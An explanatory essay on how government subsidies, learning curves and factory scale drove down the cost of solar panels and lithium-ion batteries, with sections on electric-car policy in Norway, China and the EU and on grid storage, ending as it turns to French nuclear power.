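American taxpayers were the first to fund solar power. Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, demonstrated a practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and the US Navy's Vanguard 1 satellite carried silicon cells into orbit in 1958. The cells cost far too much to use on the ground, but in space the alternative was a battery that soon ran flat. After the 1973 oil crisis, the federal government paid for research into cheaper panels and bought them in batches, each with stricter requirements than the last. President Reagan cut these programmes sharply in the early 1980s.

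Japan, which imported nearly all its oil, continued the solar research its government had funded since 1974. Companies such as Sharp and Sanyo found an early market for solar cells in pocket calculators. In 1994 the government began paying about half the cost of rooftop systems. It lowered the subsidy year by year and ended the scheme in the mid-2000s.

Germany's Renewable Energy Sources Act of 2000 created a much larger market through a feed-in tariff, a guaranteed price for renewable electricity sold to the grid. Anyone who put up solar panels could sell the power for twenty years at about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, more than ten times the wholesale price. Grid companies had to buy the power and spread the cost over electricity bills, so the scheme did not depend on the government's yearly budget. The rate for new systems fell by 5% a year, which put pressure on manufacturers to cut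 costs. In 2004 parliament removed the limit on how much solar capacity could qualify.

Spain offered a generous feed-in tariff in 2007, and the next year developers installed more solar capacity there than in any other country. The government then capped new projects and later cut payments it had promised to existing plants. In 2007, California started a rebate programme of more than $2 billion, with rebates that shrank as more people installed panels.

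Chinese companies built the factories to supply these markets. Suntech, one of the first, started in 2001 with money from the city of Wuxi and a founder who had trained at a leading Australian solar laboratory. It bought much of its equipment abroad and sold most of its panels in Europe. Local governments offered Chinese manufacturers cheap land, and state banks offered them large loans. Cheap coal power helped too, particularly in Xinjiang, where the United States has accused polysilicon makers of using forced labour. After 2011 China also became a large buyer. It now has almost half the world's solar capacity, according to IEA PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by a research programme that the IEA set up but does not control. (PV stands for photovoltaics, the technical name for solar cells.)

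Climate change was only one of the reasons for this spending. The United States wanted to power satellites and use less foreign oil, Japan wanted energy security, and China wanted exports. Many German supporters cared at least as much about replacing nuclear power. But the German law fits the definition of political will well, because a majority in parliament chose a policy it thought would work and made voters pay for it on every electricity bill.

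Solar panels were traded globally, so differences in how much countries installed mostly reflected their policies. At the end of 2010, cloudy Germany had more than 40% of the world's solar capacity, while the much sunnier and larger United States had well under a tenth. Spanish installations almost stopped in 2009, just as panels were becoming much cheaper.

The German law also allows the opposite comparison, between different technologies under the same politics. It guaranteed long-term prices for electricity from biogas and geothermal wells too, but neither became much cheaper. Biogas plants need a steady supply of crops or waste, and each geothermal well has to suit the rock beneath it. Solar panels are small, identical products that factories can make by the million. The law created a market for all three technologies, but only solar had so much room to improve.

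### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time total output doubled. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many other products. Under Wright's law, a technology's unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production:

cost = c0 × (Q/Q0)^(−b)

Here Q is the number of units ever made, c0 is the cost when that number was Q0, and b measures how steeply the cost falls. Doubling Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the percentage fall per doubling, or learning rate, is 1 − 2^(−b). The learning rate for solar panels has been about 20% since the 1970s, which gives b ≈ 0.32.

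Halving the cost takes 1/b ≈ 3.1 doublings, or 8.6 times as much cumulative production. How long that takes depends on how fast production grows. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) found that solar energy output had grown by an average of 44% a year for thirty years. If cumulative production grows at that rate, it doubles every 1.9 years and the cost halves in about 6 years. At 10% a year, it doubles every 7.3 years and the cost halves in about 23 years.

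Early purchases lower the price much more than late ones. At the end of 2010 the world had 41 GW (gigawatts, or billions of watts) of solar capacity, by IEA PVPS's count, so another 41 GW would double it. At the end of 2025 a doubling required nearly 3,000 GW. A single country could therefore push down the world price in the 2000s, as Germany did, but no country except perhaps China could do so today.

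This also changes the free-riding problem. German households paid high prices for early panels, and everyone who bought panels later benefited. In the ten-country example from the previous section, this is like one country spending money to make emissions cuts cheaper for the other nine, without requiring them to promise anything in return.

Some German economists thought this was a poor use of money. Manuel Frondel and colleagues estimated in *Economic impacts from the promotion of renewable energy technologies* (2010) that solar subsidies cost about €700 for each tonne of CO2 avoided, many times the price of an emission permit. They also pointed out that the EU's cap on emissions let other polluters use the permits that solar power freed up. Their analysis is hard to fault as an account of what the subsidies did for Germany's own emissions, but it leaves out most of the benefit to other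 countries, which depends on whether the subsidies made panels cheaper.

### What made panels cheaper

Kavlak and colleagues tried to find out by building a model of what goes into a panel's cost. They divided the cost into silicon, other materials such as glass and aluminium, and factory costs such as labour, electricity and machinery. In simplified form:

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) ÷ (watts per panel × share of panels without faults)

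Factory costs per panel fall as plants get larger. In the model, they are about 46% lower in a plant ten times as big. The researchers put figures for 1980, 2001 and 2012 into the equation and calculated how much each change had contributed to the fall in costs.

Because the changes multiply one another, altering one at a time would give shares that don't add up to the total fall in cost. Kavlak and colleagues instead multiplied a kind of average cost for the period by the logarithm of each change. Between 1980 and 2001, for example, the share of sunlight that panels converted into electricity rose from 8% to 13%. The average cost was about $12.3 a watt, so higher efficiency accounts for 12.3 × ln(13/8), or about $6, of the $25 fall.

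| Cause | Share of fall, 1980–2001 | Share of fall, 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% |
| Cheaper silicon | 18% | 3% |
| Less silicon per panel | 15% | 8% |
| Larger silicon wafers | 11% | 16% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% |
| Fewer faulty products | 7% | 7% |
| Other changes in factory costs | −5% | 4% |

Solar costs fell because of several changes, not a single invention. Research and engineering produced most of the savings in the first period, while larger factories were the main cause in the second. A typical plant could make 1 megawatt (MW) of panels a year in 1980, 13 MW in 2001 and 1,000 MW in 2012.

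MIT News' *Explaining the plummeting cost of solar power* reports a study's conclusion that policies that enlarged the market, such as feed-in tariffs, accounted for about 60% of the fall in solar costs between 1980 and 2012, and government-funded research for about 30%. Gregory Nemet, a historian of solar policy who did not take part in the study, credited growing demand in Japan, Germany, Spain, California and China.

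The 60% share credited to market-building policies depends heavily on an assumption about who produced the research gains. Kavlak and colleagues could not separate the results of public and private research, so they assigned half to each, roughly in line with spending on clean energy research. They then credited market-building policies with all the private research and all the savings from larger factories and production experience. If public research accounts for 30% of the fall in cost under this split, research as a whole accounts for about 60% and the factory savings for another 30%. The share due to market-building policies would then be about 45% if private companies produced only a quarter of the research gains, and 75% if they produced three quarters.

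Some private research would also have happened without subsidies, since satellites, calculators and remote telephone masts already needed solar cells. The results also depend on how the model is built. An earlier study by Nemet attributed 46% of the fall in costs between 1980 and 2001 to larger factories, while Kavlak and colleagues attribute 8% over the same years.

Measuring the fall in dollars also gives more weight to whatever drove it in the early years, because about $25 of the $28 fall came before 2001. In percentage terms, though, the cost fell by about 9% a year before 2001 and about 11% a year afterwards, when Germany and Spain were paying for most of the growth. Percentages are more useful for explaining how panels went from expensive to cheap, and they make the market-building policies look somewhat more important.

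### The forecasts that missed

Few energy modellers expected solar power to become so cheap. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections that nine modelling teams had made of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%, but costs fell by 15% a year. On the average projection, a system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020, when it actually cost about $20.

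Many of the models did use Wright's law, but the modellers added limits to it. Their software calculated the cheapest energy system over many decades, and without limits the result would have included building solar panels implausibly fast to get the future savings. So the modellers restricted how fast solar power could grow and set "floor costs" below which its cost could never fall. Actual costs then fell below one floor after another. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for such floors.

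Their own, simpler method is to fit Wright's law to past data and add a margin of error based on how much the technology's costs have varied. Earlier work had tested this method on 50 technologies by forecasting up to twenty years ahead from past dates, using only data from before each date. Across roughly 6,000 forecasts, the errors were about as large as expected under the method. A 2010 forecast using a basic version of Wright's law also came closer to solar's 2020 costs than the forecasts from any of the modelling teams or the IEA.

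Way and colleagues tested their method for predicting costs on solar power and other clean technologies by giving it the amount of each that people later installed. The tests therefore show how well one can predict costs when production is known, but not how well one can predict production, which depends on politics. The usual databases also contain more successes than failures, because few people keep decades of price records for failed products. Way and colleagues stress that most technologies never get steadily cheaper, and they count nuclear power and carbon capture among those that haven't.

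The bad forecasts may have weakened political will. The UN's climate science panel draws on these models, and ministers who relied on them would have expected deep emissions cuts to cost far more than they now appear to. Way and colleagues estimate that a fast switch to clean energy would save the world trillions of dollars compared with staying on fossil fuels, even without counting climate damage.

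Forecasting how much solar power people will build is still very hard. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) studied 120 cases of technology adoption and found that common methods tend to underestimate how widely a young technology will eventually spread. Its median forecast for solar output in 2050 is about 80,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, almost thirty times the 2025 level. The 90% range runs from 13,000 to 470,000 TWh, which is too wide to plan a power grid around.

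### Would panels have become cheap anyway?

This account assumes that production lowers costs. Costs may instead fall with time, as scientists learn more and other industries develop better tools. Researchers call this alternative Moore's law, after the Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, who noticed that the number of components on a computer chip doubled at regular intervals. In its general form, the law says that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, however many units anyone makes. If solar power works this way, the subsidies bought panels early at high prices and did little to make them cheaper.

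The two laws are hard to tell apart because they predict almost the same past costs. When production grows at a steady rate, a fixed percentage fall in cost per doubling of production is also a fixed percentage fall per year. With a 20% learning rate and 44% annual growth in production, Wright's law implies that costs drop by 11% every year, the same as a Moore's law set to 11%. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Béla Nagy and colleagues compared the two laws on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law forecast costs only slightly better.

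They lead to very different estimates of what would have happened without subsidies. Suppose a panel starts at $100 and, without subsidies, production would have grown by 10% a year (an invented figure) instead of 44%.

| What lowers the cost | Cost after 30 years, 44% growth | Cost after 30 years, 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Only production | $3 | $40 |
| Production and time, half each | $3 | $11 |
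| Only time | $3 | $3 |

We have only seen the world in the middle column, where all three rows agree.

Falling costs may also drive production. If panels get cheaper for an unrelated reason, people buy more of them, and a graph of cost against production will look like Wright's law even if production had no effect on cost. Way and colleagues don't establish which causes which. They prefer Wright's law because it fits the intuition that "exerting greater effort induces greater effects", and they report broadly similar conclusions when they use Moore's law instead.

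A better test needs a case where production jumped for reasons unrelated to cost. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), François Lafond and colleagues used American arms production during the Second World War, when the military ordered huge numbers of aircraft, ships and guns because it needed them. They concluded that production experience and the passage of time had each caused roughly half of the fall in costs. Weapons differ from solar panels, and a war economy is unusual in many ways, but this is probably the most direct evidence on the question.

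The history of solar power gives some support to both sides. The industry benefited greatly from progress that others had funded. Until the mid-2000s it made panels largely from silicon wafers that computer chip makers had rejected. When German and Spanish demand outgrew that supply, the price of purified silicon soared, and for a few years panels stopped getting cheaper. This pause fits neither Moore's law, which ties falling costs to time, nor Wright's law, which ties them to cumulative production, very well, since production was booming. Producers then built enough silicon plants to serve the solar industry, and prices collapsed.

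The growth in factory size is harder to explain by the passage of time alone. Larger factories caused more than a third of the fall in cost after 2001. A typical factory in 2012 could make 1,000 MW of panels a year, while the whole world bought a few hundred megawatts in 2001. Nobody would have built a factory that large without expecting far more customers, and most customers at the time needed subsidies.

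So the truth may be close to the middle row of the table. In that case, without subsidies, panels would reach $3 around year 48 instead of year 30. That 18-year delay is shorter than the 85 years that Wright's law alone would imply, but it is still more than twice the seven years that the 1.5°C carbon budget allows for reaching zero emissions.

### How the subsidies gained and lost support

Germany's tariff soon produced the kind of policy feedback Meckling and colleagues described. By 2004 panel makers, installers and farmers with panels on their barns were lobbying for the tariff, and they later fought proposals to cut it.

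But the tariff also created opponents. Panel prices fell faster than the government lowered the rate, so investors made large profits and rushed to build. By 2014 the renewable energy surcharge, of which solar was a large part, made up about a fifth of a household's electricity price. Meanwhile, Chinese competition bankrupted many German panel makers, which had been among the tariff's strongest supporters. The surviving makers wanted duties on Chinese panels, but installers did not. The government cut the tariff sharply, and although panels were cheaper than ever, yearly installations fell from more than 7 GW in 2012 to less than 2 GW in 2015.

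German subsidies also built political support for solar power in China. By 2011 Chinese solar manufacturers were large employers in several provinces, but European demand was weakening and trade disputes were starting. The Chinese government introduced a national feed-in tariff that year and raised its solar targets several times soon after, partly to keep the factories busy. German households had paid for much of the growth of an industry whose interests then helped shape Chinese policy, an effect the German government had not planned.

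### Solar power in 2026

The world added 605 GW of solar capacity in 2025, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), which reports figures from the IEA. Solar panels generated about 2,800 TWh, more than 8% of the world's electricity and over twice as much as in 2022. Their output rose by 600 TWh that year, the largest annual increase to date for any energy source, excluding rebounds from economic shocks. IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) puts total solar capacity at around 2,800 GW, more than any other source of electricity. Capacity overstates solar power's share of generation because panels produce nothing at night and little under thick cloud. Over a year, they average roughly an eighth of their rated output.

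IEA PVPS reports higher figures of 698 GW added and 2,974 GW in total. It includes expert estimates of systems missing from official statistics and counts the full rated output of the panels, while some countries report only what a plant can send to the grid.

Whole solar plants have become cheaper along with the panels. Their cost has fallen by 88% since 2010, according to International Renewable Energy Agency figures in Kizhakedath's *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* (2026).

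Policy still affects how much solar people build, even at these prices. In June 2025 China replaced fixed tariffs for new projects with auctions. Developers rushed to finish before the change and slowed down afterwards, according to the IEA. SolarPower Europe, an industry association, expects Chinese installations to fall 24% in 2026, the first drop in more than twenty years, and world installations to fall 8%, PV Tech reports.

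The IEA expects another 3,600 GW of solar capacity between 2026 and 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*), an average of 600 GW a year, about the same as in 2025. Total capacity would grow from 2,800 GW to 6,400 GW, or 1.2 doublings. At a 20% learning rate, costs would fall by about 23%, or a little over 4% a year. The forecast may be too low, since the IEA has a record of underestimating solar power. But if yearly sales do level off, Wright's law implies that costs will fall more slowly too.

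Recent solar panel prices understate costs because Chinese factories can make far more panels than the world buys. IEA PVPS found that panel prices in China had fallen by more than 60% since early 2023. Manufacturers have lost nearly $5 billion in total since early 2024, so their shareholders and lenders have been paying for part of the world's solar power. That part is fairly small, about 0.4 cents a watt when spread over the 1,300 GW installed in 2024 and 2025. The total probably leaves out some companies' losses, but panels would still be cheap if manufacturers broke even.

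Manufacturers and governments are now trying to raise prices or control supply. Eight Chinese producers of polysilicon, the purified silicon in solar cells, pledged in August to act together on pricing (Willis 2026, *Tongwei, GCL Tech, Daqo among eight polysilicon leaders*). SMM's *US Extends Tariff Exclusions, China Eyes Export Curbs* reports that in October China proposed export controls on 12 solar manufacturing technologies. The controls would make it harder for other countries to build their own factories. US trade policy has raised prices for American buyers. Panels in the US now cost more than 40 cents a watt, according to *US module prices reach over $0.40/W after Section 232 rules* (2026), around four times the Chinese price in 2025.

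### What cheap panels leave unsolved

The world's factories could supply roughly 1,000 GW of solar panels a year, about 40% more than the world installed in 2025. IEA PVPS finds that in a growing number of countries, the main obstacles are now permits, grid connections and the low value of electricity at midday.

All the solar panels in a region produce most of their power at the same hours. As more people install them, the midday price of electricity falls, sometimes below zero, and grid operators order some plants to switch off. Suppose a solar plant's electricity costs $40 per megawatt-hour to produce, of which the panels account for $10. While the midday price is $50, the plant is profitable. If so many others get built that the price drops to $25, a new plant would lose money even if its panels were free, because the land, wiring, labour and financing still cost $30. (These numbers are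 invented, but the proportions are not far-fetched.)

This problem grows with solar power's share of electricity. IEA PVPS estimates that panels could now meet more than 10% of demand in 35 countries, up from 18 two years earlier. In Spain and Greece they could meet around 30%, before subtracting the power that grid operators turn away.

Storing the midday surplus until the evening helps, and batteries have become much cheaper. Developers also use cheap panels to make better use of scarce grid connections. One Indian project has 600 MW of panels behind a 350 MW connection, so it wastes or stores some power at noon but uses the connection's full capacity for more hours of the day. IEA PVPS reports storage mandates in China and India, along with a Chinese rule that grid operators must be able to adjust the output of small solar systems.

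Cheap panels do much less to speed up power lines and permits. A new high-voltage line can take a decade, mostly because officials have to approve its route and landowners can object. The United States added less solar capacity in 2025 than in 2024, partly because developers were waiting for grid connections and electrical equipment. Germany could create demand for panels with a single law and let competition between manufacturers bring down costs, but a government that wants more power lines has to win support in each place they cross.

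## Batteries and electric vehicles

Sony put the first commercial lithium-ion battery on sale in 1991, to power a camcorder. For about the next twenty years, most of these batteries went into cameras, laptops and phones, whose makers paid high prices because the alternatives were heavier. Solar power had only small markets like this before governments began subsidising it, so batteries are probably the best evidence of how far a clean technology can advance without climate policy. Governments helped mostly through research. For example, John Goodenough's laboratory at Oxford University developed Sony's cathode material in 1980.

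### What made battery cells cheaper

Ziegler and Trancik (2020), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, combined 25 sets of price data and found that the price of lithium-ion cells per kilowatt-hour of capacity had fallen by about 97% since 1991. Between 1992 and 2016 it fell by 13% a year, with a learning rate of 20%, about the same as for solar panels. The learning rate is uncertain because it changes a good deal with the choice of start and end years.

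Electronics companies wanted small cells as well as cheap ones. When Ziegler and Trancik included energy per litre in their measure of what buyers get, they found a higher learning rate of 27%. They suggested that batteries for power grids, where size hardly matters, might therefore fall in price faster. By 2025 grid batteries had become the cheapest kind, according to ESS News' *BNEF*.

In *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (2021), Ziegler, Song and Trancik then applied the method that Kavlak and colleagues had used for solar panels. They estimated that the cost of making a cylindrical cell fell from $810 per kWh in the late 1990s to $210 in the early 2010s. They attributed 38% of the fall, the largest share, to packing more charge into a cell of the same size. A standard cell, slightly bigger than an AA battery, held 1.7 ampere-hours in the first period and 3.1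 in the second. The steel can costs about the same in both cases, so its cost per unit of charge falls by 1 − 1.7/3.1, or 45%. Cheaper cathode materials contributed another 18% of the overall fall.

The researchers attribute 54% of the fall in battery costs to research and development, 30% to larger factories and bulk purchasing, and only 2% to experience on the production line. Advances in chemistry and materials account for about half of the fall. These shares depend partly on judgement. The researchers could not tell why cathode materials got cheaper, so they split that saving equally between research, scale and outside causes such as metal prices, and they counted work on pilot production lines as research. But research had the largest share under nearly every alternative split they tried.

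Ziegler and colleagues' data end in 2015, when electric cars were still a small market. They argue that their conclusions hold for later years because most of the fall in dollars had already happened. For cars, though, the later fall in cost matters most. The cells for a 60 kWh car battery would have cost $48,600 in the late 1990s and $12,600 in the early 2010s, still more than many people pay for a used car. At this year's average price of $78 per kWh for electric car cells, they cost about $4,700. Electronics buyers paid for most of the first drop, and car buyers, many of them subsidised, probably paid for most of the second. Ziegler and colleagues leave open how much electric car policy contributed.

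### How cheap is cheap enough?

An electric car's battery pack combines many cells with wiring, cooling and a case. The average pack price fell from $1,474 per kWh in 2010 to $108 in 2025, according to the research firm BloombergNEF (McKerracher, *New Record Lows for Battery Prices*). On 1 December 2026, BloombergNEF reported a rise to $117, or 5% after inflation, only the second increase since 2010. *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (Joule Post, 2026) attributes the rise to strong demand for grid storage, more expensive materials, Chinese tax changes and North American tariffs. The price of packs for electric cars rose only 2%, to $104. BloombergNEF expects the average to fall again in 2027.

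Analysts long treated $100 per kWh as the point at which electric cars would match petrol cars on price. The reasoning is roughly this:

break-even price = (cost of petrol car − cost of electric car without its battery) ÷ battery size

The battery price at which an electric car costs no more to make than a petrol car depends on the size of its battery. Suppose the electric car without its battery costs $6,000 less to make, because it needs no engine, gearbox or exhaust. The two cars then cost the same at $100 per kWh if the battery holds 60 kWh, but only at $75 per kWh if it holds 80 kWh. Carmakers have spent much of the saving from cheaper batteries on bigger vehicles. The IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) estimates that the average battery car in Germany would have cost about 20% less in 2025 without the shift to larger models since 2021.

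Battery packs averaged about $86 per kWh in China in 2025, and nearly 70% of the battery cars sold there were cheaper than their petrol equivalents before any government incentive. European packs averaged $135, and the average battery car in Germany still cost about 20% more than its petrol equivalent. Battery prices explain only part of that difference. At Chinese pack prices, a German buyer would save about $2,900 on a 60 kWh car, but a 20% premium on a $35,000 petrol car is $7,000. Chinese manufacturers' production costs are also about 35% lower than those in rich countries, according to IEA's *Electric Car Markets in a Time of Uncertainty* (2026).

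These comparisons leave out running costs, which are usually lower for electric cars. A taxi driver may therefore save money with an electric car that would be a poor deal for someone who drives only at weekends.

### Norway and Switzerland

Norway taxes most new cars heavily but has exempted electric ones from its registration tax since the 1990s and from its 25% value-added tax (VAT) since 2001. In 2025 the VAT exemption saved the buyer of a 400,000-kroner (about $37,000) electric car 100,000 kroner. Electric cars have also had discounted or free toll roads, ferries and parking, and access to bus lanes. About 97% of new cars in Norway in 2025 were electric, including the less than 2% that were plug-in hybrids.

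Switzerland is about as rich as Norway, and it also has no large carmaker to protect and gets little electricity from fossil fuels. Its buyers could choose from nearly the same models. But it taxes new cars lightly and has no national purchase subsidy, and in 2024 it ended electric cars' exemption from its 4% import tax. That year about 19% of new cars in Switzerland ran on batteries alone, compared with 89% in Norway.

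Taxes don't explain the whole difference. Most Norwegians own their homes, while most Swiss people rent, and tenants often struggle to get a charger installed. Still, I doubt housing could explain a gap of 70 percentage points, and differences in technology can't explain it.

Norway's earlier experience shows the opposite case, tax incentives without good electric cars. The main tax exemptions were in place by 2001, but in 2010 fewer than one in a hundred new cars was electric, because the models on offer were mostly tiny, slow or short of range. Sales took off under the same tax breaks after the Nissan Leaf arrived in 2011 and the Tesla Model S in 2013.

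Other countries can't easily copy Norway, because a tax exemption is worth little where car taxes are low. Such exemptions are also expensive. According to the IEA, Norway, Denmark and Turkey accounted for less than 15% of electric car sales in Europe's 15 largest markets in 2025 but over 75% of the government support. Norway is now phasing out its VAT exemption and plans to end it in 2028.

### How China built its market

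China began subsidising electric vehicles in 2009, first for buses and taxis and soon for private buyers. Its leaders wanted to import less oil and clean up city air. They also saw a chance to compete in a technology where foreign carmakers lacked the long lead they had in petrol engines. For several years, only cars with batteries from a list of approved suppliers qualified for the subsidy, and the list left out the big South Korean and Japanese companies. This gave Chinese battery makers such as CATL a protected market in which to grow.

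From 2019 carmakers also had to earn credits by making electric cars. That year a company needed credits equal to 10% of the number of petrol cars it made or imported, and a long-range electric car earned up to five credits. A company with a million petrol cars needed 100,000 credits, which it could earn by making as few as 20,000 long-range electric cars. A company that fell short could buy credits from those with a surplus, so makers of petrol cars paid makers of electric ones, at no cost to the government's budget.

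City licence plate rules gave drivers another reason to buy electric cars. Shanghai auctioned plates for petrol cars at around 90,000 yuan, about $13,000, but gave electric car buyers plates for free. Beijing allocated petrol plates by lottery, with odds often worse than one in a thousand. Both cities had already restricted plates to limit traffic, so they could favour electric cars without spending money or introducing an unpopular new tax.

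China's policy was broader than Norway's because it created manufacturers as well as buyers. It also supported lithium iron phosphate (LFP), a battery chemistry that contains no nickel or cobalt. American researchers identified the material in the 1990s, but Chinese companies produced it in bulk, at first largely for subsidised buses. LFP cells now average $58 per kWh, the lowest price in BloombergNEF's survey. Norway's exemptions helped the early models survive, but Norway is too small to have changed the world price of batteries much.

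### Europe's 2035 rule

The EU limits the average CO2 emissions of each carmaker's new cars and counts battery cars as zero. If a company's petrol cars average 120 grams per kilometre, battery cars must make up about 22% of its sales (1 − 94/120) to meet the 2025 limit of about 94 grams. The fine is €95 per gram over the limit for every car sold, so a company that sold a million cars and exceeded the limit by 10 grams would owe €950 million.

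In 2023 the EU agreed to lower its limit on CO2 emissions from new cars to zero by 2035, which would in effect ban new petrol and diesel cars. Germany delayed the final vote until the European Commission promised a way for cars that run only on synthetic fuels to be sold after that date. In 2025, with carmakers warning of huge fines, the EU let them average their emissions over 2025–2027 instead of meeting the limit each year. That December the Commission proposed cutting the 2035 target from 100% to 90% below 2021 levels and letting carmakers offset the rest with low-carbon European steel and cleaner fuels.

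The limit tightens in steps, which makes its effect easier to see. It hardly changed between 2021 and 2024. Batteries became much cheaper late in that period, but Europe's electric car sales stagnated after 2022 and average electric car prices rose. In 2025 the limit tightened by 15%, carmakers brought out cheaper models such as the Renault 5, and sales grew by more than 30%. The IEA attributes the increase to the stricter limit. Cheaper batteries had apparently made it possible to sell affordable electric cars sooner, but carmakers earned more from large ones. They had little reason to offer cheaper models until the rule made it costly not to sell them.

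### When the subsidies ended

| Country | What ended | What happened to sales |
|---|---|---|
| China | Last national purchase subsidy, end of 2022 | Electric cars up by more than a third in 2023 |
| Germany | Purchase subsidy, December 2023 | Battery cars down 27% in 2024 |
| New Zealand | Clean Car Discount, end of 2023 | Electric cars down 70% in 2024 |
| Canada | Federal rebate, early 2025 | Electric cars down more than 30% in 2025 |

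The falls seem to overstate the lasting effect, because many people hurried to buy before the deadline. American sales similarly rose before federal tax credits ended in September 2025 and fell afterward. New Zealand also began charging electric car owners for road use in 2024. German electric car sales recovered quickly, rising 50% in 2025 to a record 850,000, about 30% of new cars. The stricter EU limit, tax breaks for company cars and cheaper models helped. The government still reintroduced subsidies in 2026, this time linked to household income.

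China's car market had earlier reacted to a subsidy cut much as Germany's did. In mid-2019 the government halved the subsidy for long-range cars, from 50,000 to 25,000 yuan, and sales were lower than a year earlier in every remaining month of 2019. When the subsidy ended at the end of 2022, it was worth at most 12,600 yuan, and about half of the battery cars on sale were already cheaper than petrol equivalents, so buyers lost less money and needed it less. They also kept a full exemption from the 10% purchase tax until January 2026, when the government halved the exemption. Electric car sales in China fell in the first half of 2026, but total car sales fell by more than 20%, and the IEA expects the electric share to rise from almost 55% in 2025 to over 60% in 2026.

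### Where electric cars are selling

Worldwide, people bought more than 20 million electric cars in 2025, a quarter of all new cars. About 65% of them ran on batteries alone, and the rest were plug-in hybrids. Electric cars made up 24% of new car sales in the first half of 2026, and the IEA expects 29% for the whole year, partly because high oil prices have raised demand. Only about 5% of the cars on the road are electric, since most owners keep a car for many years.

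Some of the fastest growth in electric car sales is in poorer countries. In developing economies other than China, sales rose by around 80% in 2025 to almost 1.2 million, and 60% of those cars came from China. Electric cars made up nearly 40% of new cars in Vietnam, almost a quarter in Thailand and 15% in Indonesia. In India the share was still about 4%. In Japan, a far richer country, it was under 3%, largely because Japanese carmakers had concentrated on ordinary hybrids.

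Nearly all of the fast-growing markets gave electric cars tax or import duty breaks, so low prices alone did not cause this growth. The IEA projects that under current policies, the economics will keep sales growing in China and a few emerging markets. Elsewhere, it expects emissions and fuel standards to account for most of the growth, and sales to stall in many places that lack them.

### Tariffs on Chinese cars

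Chinese electric car exports more than doubled in the first half of 2026, and over a million exported cars still have no recorded buyer abroad. Governments with their own car industries have tried to limit these imports. The United States raised its tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100% in 2024, which keeps them almost entirely out. The EU added duties of up to 35% to its usual 10% that year after investigating Chinese subsidies. The added duties don't cover plug-in hybrids, and Chinese companies have continued to gain customers there. Mexico imposed a 50% tariff in January 2026. In 2025, Chinese battery cars sold there for about 10% less than the average petrol car, an advantage the tariff could easily eliminate.

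Tariffs may raise prices less where Chinese companies respond by building local factories. BYD, China's largest electric car maker, moved production of the Dolphin model it sells in Thailand from China to Thailand to keep its incentives. The car's list price fell from 700,000 to 640,000 baht.

Battery prices show the cost of trade protection more clearly. In 2025, packs cost about $10 per kWh more in Europe than in North America. This year, the European price fell 4% to $130 as buyers there bought cheaper Chinese batteries, while tariffs and the cost of local production pushed the North American price up 16% to $145. A 60 kWh pack now costs $900 more in North America than in Europe. Kothari reports in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up* that several American carmakers and battery companies have also switched some production from cars to grid storage.

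### Batteries on the grid

Grid batteries can save some of the midday solar surplus for the evening. Since 2024, they have at times been California's largest source of electricity in the early evening. BloombergNEF expects companies to install 45% more storage worldwide in 2026 than in 2025 (Colthorpe, 2026, *Global energy storage deployments will see 45% year-on-year ‘growth surge’ in 2026*). It forecasts a total of 3.1 terawatts of storage by 2036, slightly more than the world's present solar capacity.

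The price of grid battery racks fell 45% in 2025. It rose 23% in 2026, to $89 per kWh, mainly because Chinese demand exceeded the supply of LFP cells. China had already dropped its requirement to pair new solar and wind farms with batteries, so the demand no longer depended on that rule.

The cost of storing a unit of electricity depends on how often the owner uses the battery. *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？* (陆, 2026) reports that Chinese storage plants complete around 350 charging cycles a year in the better regions but only 150 to 250 in most others. Dividing the price by the number of cycles over an assumed 15-year life gives a rough cost per megawatt-hour (MWh), which ignores interest, installation, wear and lost energy.

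| Equipment | Price per kWh | Cost per MWh at 350 cycles a year | Cost per MWh at 200 cycles a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery rack alone | $89 | $17 | $30 |
| Tesla Megapack 3, with inverter and controls | $278 | $53 | $93 |

If midday power costs $25 and evening power sells for $80, the $55 difference just covers the Megapack's cost at 350 cycles a year but falls far short at 200. Market rules that determine how often batteries run can therefore matter as much as the price of the cells. Trade policy matters too. Complete storage systems in China cost about a third as much as American ones in 2025, and Colthorpe (2026), in *Lazard*, reports that American storage costs have risen since restrictions on Chinese cells took effect.

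Batteries are much less useful for storing summer solar power for winter. A battery used only for that would cycle once a year, and over 15 years the rack alone would cost about $5,900 per MWh delivered. Even if racks became ten times cheaper, the cost would still be several times what most households pay for electricity, so a grid that relies on sun and wind also needs another source for long periods with little of either.

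## Nuclear power in France and the United States

A nuclear reactor can run through the dark, windless winter weeks that batteries can't cover. But while solar panels and batteries became cheaper as companies made more of them, reactors mostly became more expensive. Way and colleagues note that nuclear output grew about as fast in the 1970s as solar output does now, even though nuclear costs were rising. France built dozens of reactors anyway, so it is probably the best test of what a determined government can do with a technology that isn't getting cheaper.

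### The Messmer plan

During the 1973 oil crisis, France met about 70% of its energy needs with imported oil, according to Works in Progress' *Liberté, égalité, radioactivité*. Britain and West Germany had plenty of coal. In March 1974, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced that Électricité de France (EDF), the state electricity monopoly, would order about 13 GW of reactors within two years. The main aim was energy sovereignty rather than lower emissions, according to the French grid operator RTE.

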